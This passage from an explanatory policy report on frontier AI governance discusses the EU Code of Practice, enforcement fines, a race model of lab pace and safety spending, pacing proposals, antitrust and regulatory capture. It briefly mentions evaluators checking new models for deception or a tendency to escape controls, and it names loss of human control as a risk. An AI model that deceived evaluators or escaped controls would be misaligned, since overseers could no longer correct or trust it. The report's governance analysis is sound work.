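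The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a company can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission with input from about a thousand companies, researchers and other participants. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, a developer must assess these dangers, compare them with limits it set in advance, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. In most cases it also needs outside evaluators, and it must report serious incidents.

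OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act but has to demonstrate its compliance another way. The Code therefore comes closer than the Accord to setting a minimum standard for all competitors, though each developer chooses its own limits for acceptable risk.

A third instrument is the harmonized standard, a technical specification from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The law presumes that a company which follows one complies with the requirements it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, in some cases until August 2028, partly because companies did not have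 the standards they needed to prepare. The Code is meant to serve in place of a harmonized standard for general-purpose models until one exists.

| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | EU harmonized standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The White House and the companies | Independent experts, for the Commission | CEN and CENELEC |
| Whom it binds | Six companies, by promise | Companies that sign it, while the AI Act binds the rest too | Nobody directly |
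| What it measures | Whether controls and audits are in place and working | How a developer assesses and limits four dangers | Mostly the safety of high-risk uses |
| What follows a breach | No stated penalty | The Commission can act if the company has also broken the AI Act | The company must prove in another way that it complies |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the Commission caught one breach in four, the expected fine would be at most €150 million, or less than three days' revenue. A company might accept that to launch a month earlier. But the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which could cost the company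 much more.

The AI Act is weaker on models that a lab uses only internally, which may include its most dangerous one. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers can dispute where that exemption ends.

### More safety work in a race that continues

Gan applies the race model to the Accord and finds that it would not slow the labs. Each lab would still choose its own pace, so it would gain as much as before by finishing early. But audits might lead labs to do more safety work. To test how much that could help, Gan has every lab in the model spend a larger share of its computing power on safety. The last column shows the result if a common rule also set the pace of capability research.

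| Share spent on safety | Share racing labs spend on capability research | Share left for customers | Probability of catastrophe if labs race | Probability under a common rule on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 45% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if labs did not respond by speeding up. They are less willing to wait because, with some of the danger already removed, another month of delay reduces it by less.

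This response explains only a small part of the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent. By Gan's formulas, if labs spent 25 percent on safety and kept research at 50 percent, the probability would be about 46 percent. Most of the remaining danger comes from the original pace. Under the common rule, labs take years longer, which gives them time to learn to control each level of capability before reaching the next.

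The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. In the last row of the table, the labs have no computing power left to serve customers. They accept this because their payoffs leave out current sales, but a real company that did the same would lose nearly all its revenue. A lab that kept some computing power for customers would have to do less research, and the safety requirement would then reduce the danger by more than Gan calculates.

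The results may be too favorable to the Accord, which does not require companies to spend 25 percent of their computing power, or any other amount, on safety. If an audit only confirms that a company has the right documents, the share might not rise. Gan does not model how well audits work. An audit might also make safety research more productive without using more computing power. Gan tries several such improvements, and racing labs lose between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit by going faster.

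Like the model's other results, these figures are better evidence that safety work and pace have separate effects than of how large each effect is.

### When only one lab slows down

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves only about 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three follow the rule, it falls to 6 percent.

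The main reason is that each lab creates only a third of the danger. If the other two kept their original pace, the probability would still be about 61 percent. They slow down a little because the cautious lab is no longer a serious competitor, so each has one strong rival instead of two. The cautious lab's chance of winning falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Few companies would accept that, and their investors might not let them.

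A less drastic step by one lab reduces the risk by less, but achieves a similar fraction of what a common rule could. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs do so. The single lab's cut therefore achieves 30 percent of the reduction possible if all three act.

If one lab slows down, its rivals might not. Gan finds that when one of three labs cuts its research slightly, the other two slow down if the prize is more than three times each lab's other stake, and speed up if it is less. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that stake. The model also leaves out persuasion. If a lab showed it could test thoroughly and still sell its models, governments or customers might demand thorough testing from other labs.

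A promise by all three labs to slow down would also fail without enforcement, because each lab could improve its chances by breaking the promise while its rivals kept it. Each lab is in the same position as the firm whose customers would not notice, so it needs the threat of a penalty rather than reassurance that its rivals will comply.

### Proposals to regulate the pace

Some proposals would directly limit the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training. It would also make a lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

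A 90-day wait before a lab uses a new model in its own research gives evaluators time to look for deception or a tendency to escape controls. Without the wait, a lab whose new model doubles the speed of its research may have an even stronger model before anybody has studied the first. During the wait, the lab can still do research with its older models, so progress continues more slowly.

If only one lab waited 90 days, it would fall behind the others. In Gan's baseline, the delay would be worthwhile for that lab only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by about 0.25. If every lab had to wait, a reduction of about 0.0075 would be enough, because no lab would fall behind.

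One wait might not make a large difference, but if labs built four much stronger models during the period Gan studies, four waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 8 to 12 months. Gan calculates that the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than 12 months would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. That rule spreads the delay over the whole period by limiting research, so the result for Amodei's waits could differ. Three-quarters of the danger in the baseline comes in the last three months at full speed, so the timing of the waits would matter a great deal. A rule that applied whenever capability rose by a set amount would put more waits in those months than a rule with fixed dates.

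The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors estimate the risk at each company and that the government cap it. The group judges that this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Under such a rule, a lab could move faster if it first made its models safer, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety. But the assessors would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and two careful teams could reach very different figures.

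Inspectors would find a limit on internal use harder to check than a limit on releases. Anyone can see when a company launches a model, but employees could use an unreleased one for research without customers or rivals knowing. Evaluators inside the labs could examine computer logs and interview staff. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on frontier development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. The phrase "much stronger" would still need a measurable definition. Otherwise, a lab could reach the same point through several smaller steps and never have to wait.

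A national law would also not cover some foreign competitors. An American lab that waited 90 days might lose ground to a Chinese one, which could make it harder for Congress to pass the law or keep it in force. This problem is smaller the further behind the foreign lab is, because a wait that cuts a lead from nine months to six is less risky for the leader than one that ends the lead.

The US government is not currently offering to limit the pace of AI development. When the companies signed the Accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit development, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026).

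### Antitrust law when rivals set standards

Companies could try to agree on a pace, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Accord's signatories plan to "meet regularly to establish standards," and the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, warns that this may raise antitrust concerns.

The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without asking whether it had benefits. They usually judge joint work on technical standards under the "rule of reason," weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this rule to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. An agreement on how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would probably be fairly safe legally. An agreement to hold back new models for three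 months would be riskier, because a court could see it as a plan to keep better products from customers.

Gan argues for treating standards on safety and research pace differently from agreements on prices or output. A slower pace would free computing power to serve customers with existing models, although customers would wait longer for better ones. But Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose overall, and it does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

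A case from the car industry shows why regulators are cautious about safety agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The three carmakers had agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. AI companies that meet to set a minimum safety standard could similarly agree not to exceed it, which would stop the most careful company from doing more.

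Legislation would avoid much of this problem, since companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with their competitors. American antitrust law generally lets rivals lobby together for such a law. Independent auditors could also reduce the need for companies to share commercial secrets with each other, by examining each company's plans separately and publishing only whether the company met the standard.

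### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios. Chen similarly argues that the call for a slowdown let the largest labs present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, which smaller competitors may be unable to afford to follow.

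Fixed costs partly support the argument that common standards favor large developers. If testing a model to the required standard costs $10 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10 percent for one that earns $100 million. The larger company might welcome the standard even if it didn't improve safety.

The Accord does not yet have this effect, because it binds only the six companies that signed it. The concern would be more serious if Congress made the signatories' standards law for everyone. An earlier dispute concerned a voluntary federal framework for frontier models, which followed a White House meeting with leading AI companies in August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the rules private and that smaller labs objected. A company that cannot read the rules cannot prepare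 for them or check whether they favor its competitors.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a company's self-interest does not make its argument wrong. Amodei's plan would let the government block training at Anthropic too. In 2018 Microsoft called for rules on its own facial recognition products. Askell and colleagues explain that a company might sincerely want such rules because safeguards against misuse can cost it more than they earn. Even a company that wants the safeguards may therefore need a rule that makes its competitors pay for them too.

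Lawmakers can also limit the burden on small firms. The EU's strictest duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which exempts most startups. The threshold doesn't help a new lab that wants to compete with OpenAI, but exempting that lab would defeat the purpose of the rule, because its models could be just as dangerous. A government could instead pay for some of the lab's testing.

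Gan's model complicates the objection. In the model, keeping out a fourth frontier lab reduces racing, so some rules that protect established companies might also reduce risk. But in the baseline, excluding that lab lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 81 to 75 percent, while a common limit on pace lowers it to about 6 percent without excluding anyone. The danger of a race is therefore a stronger argument for regulating the leading companies than for letting them decide who may join them.
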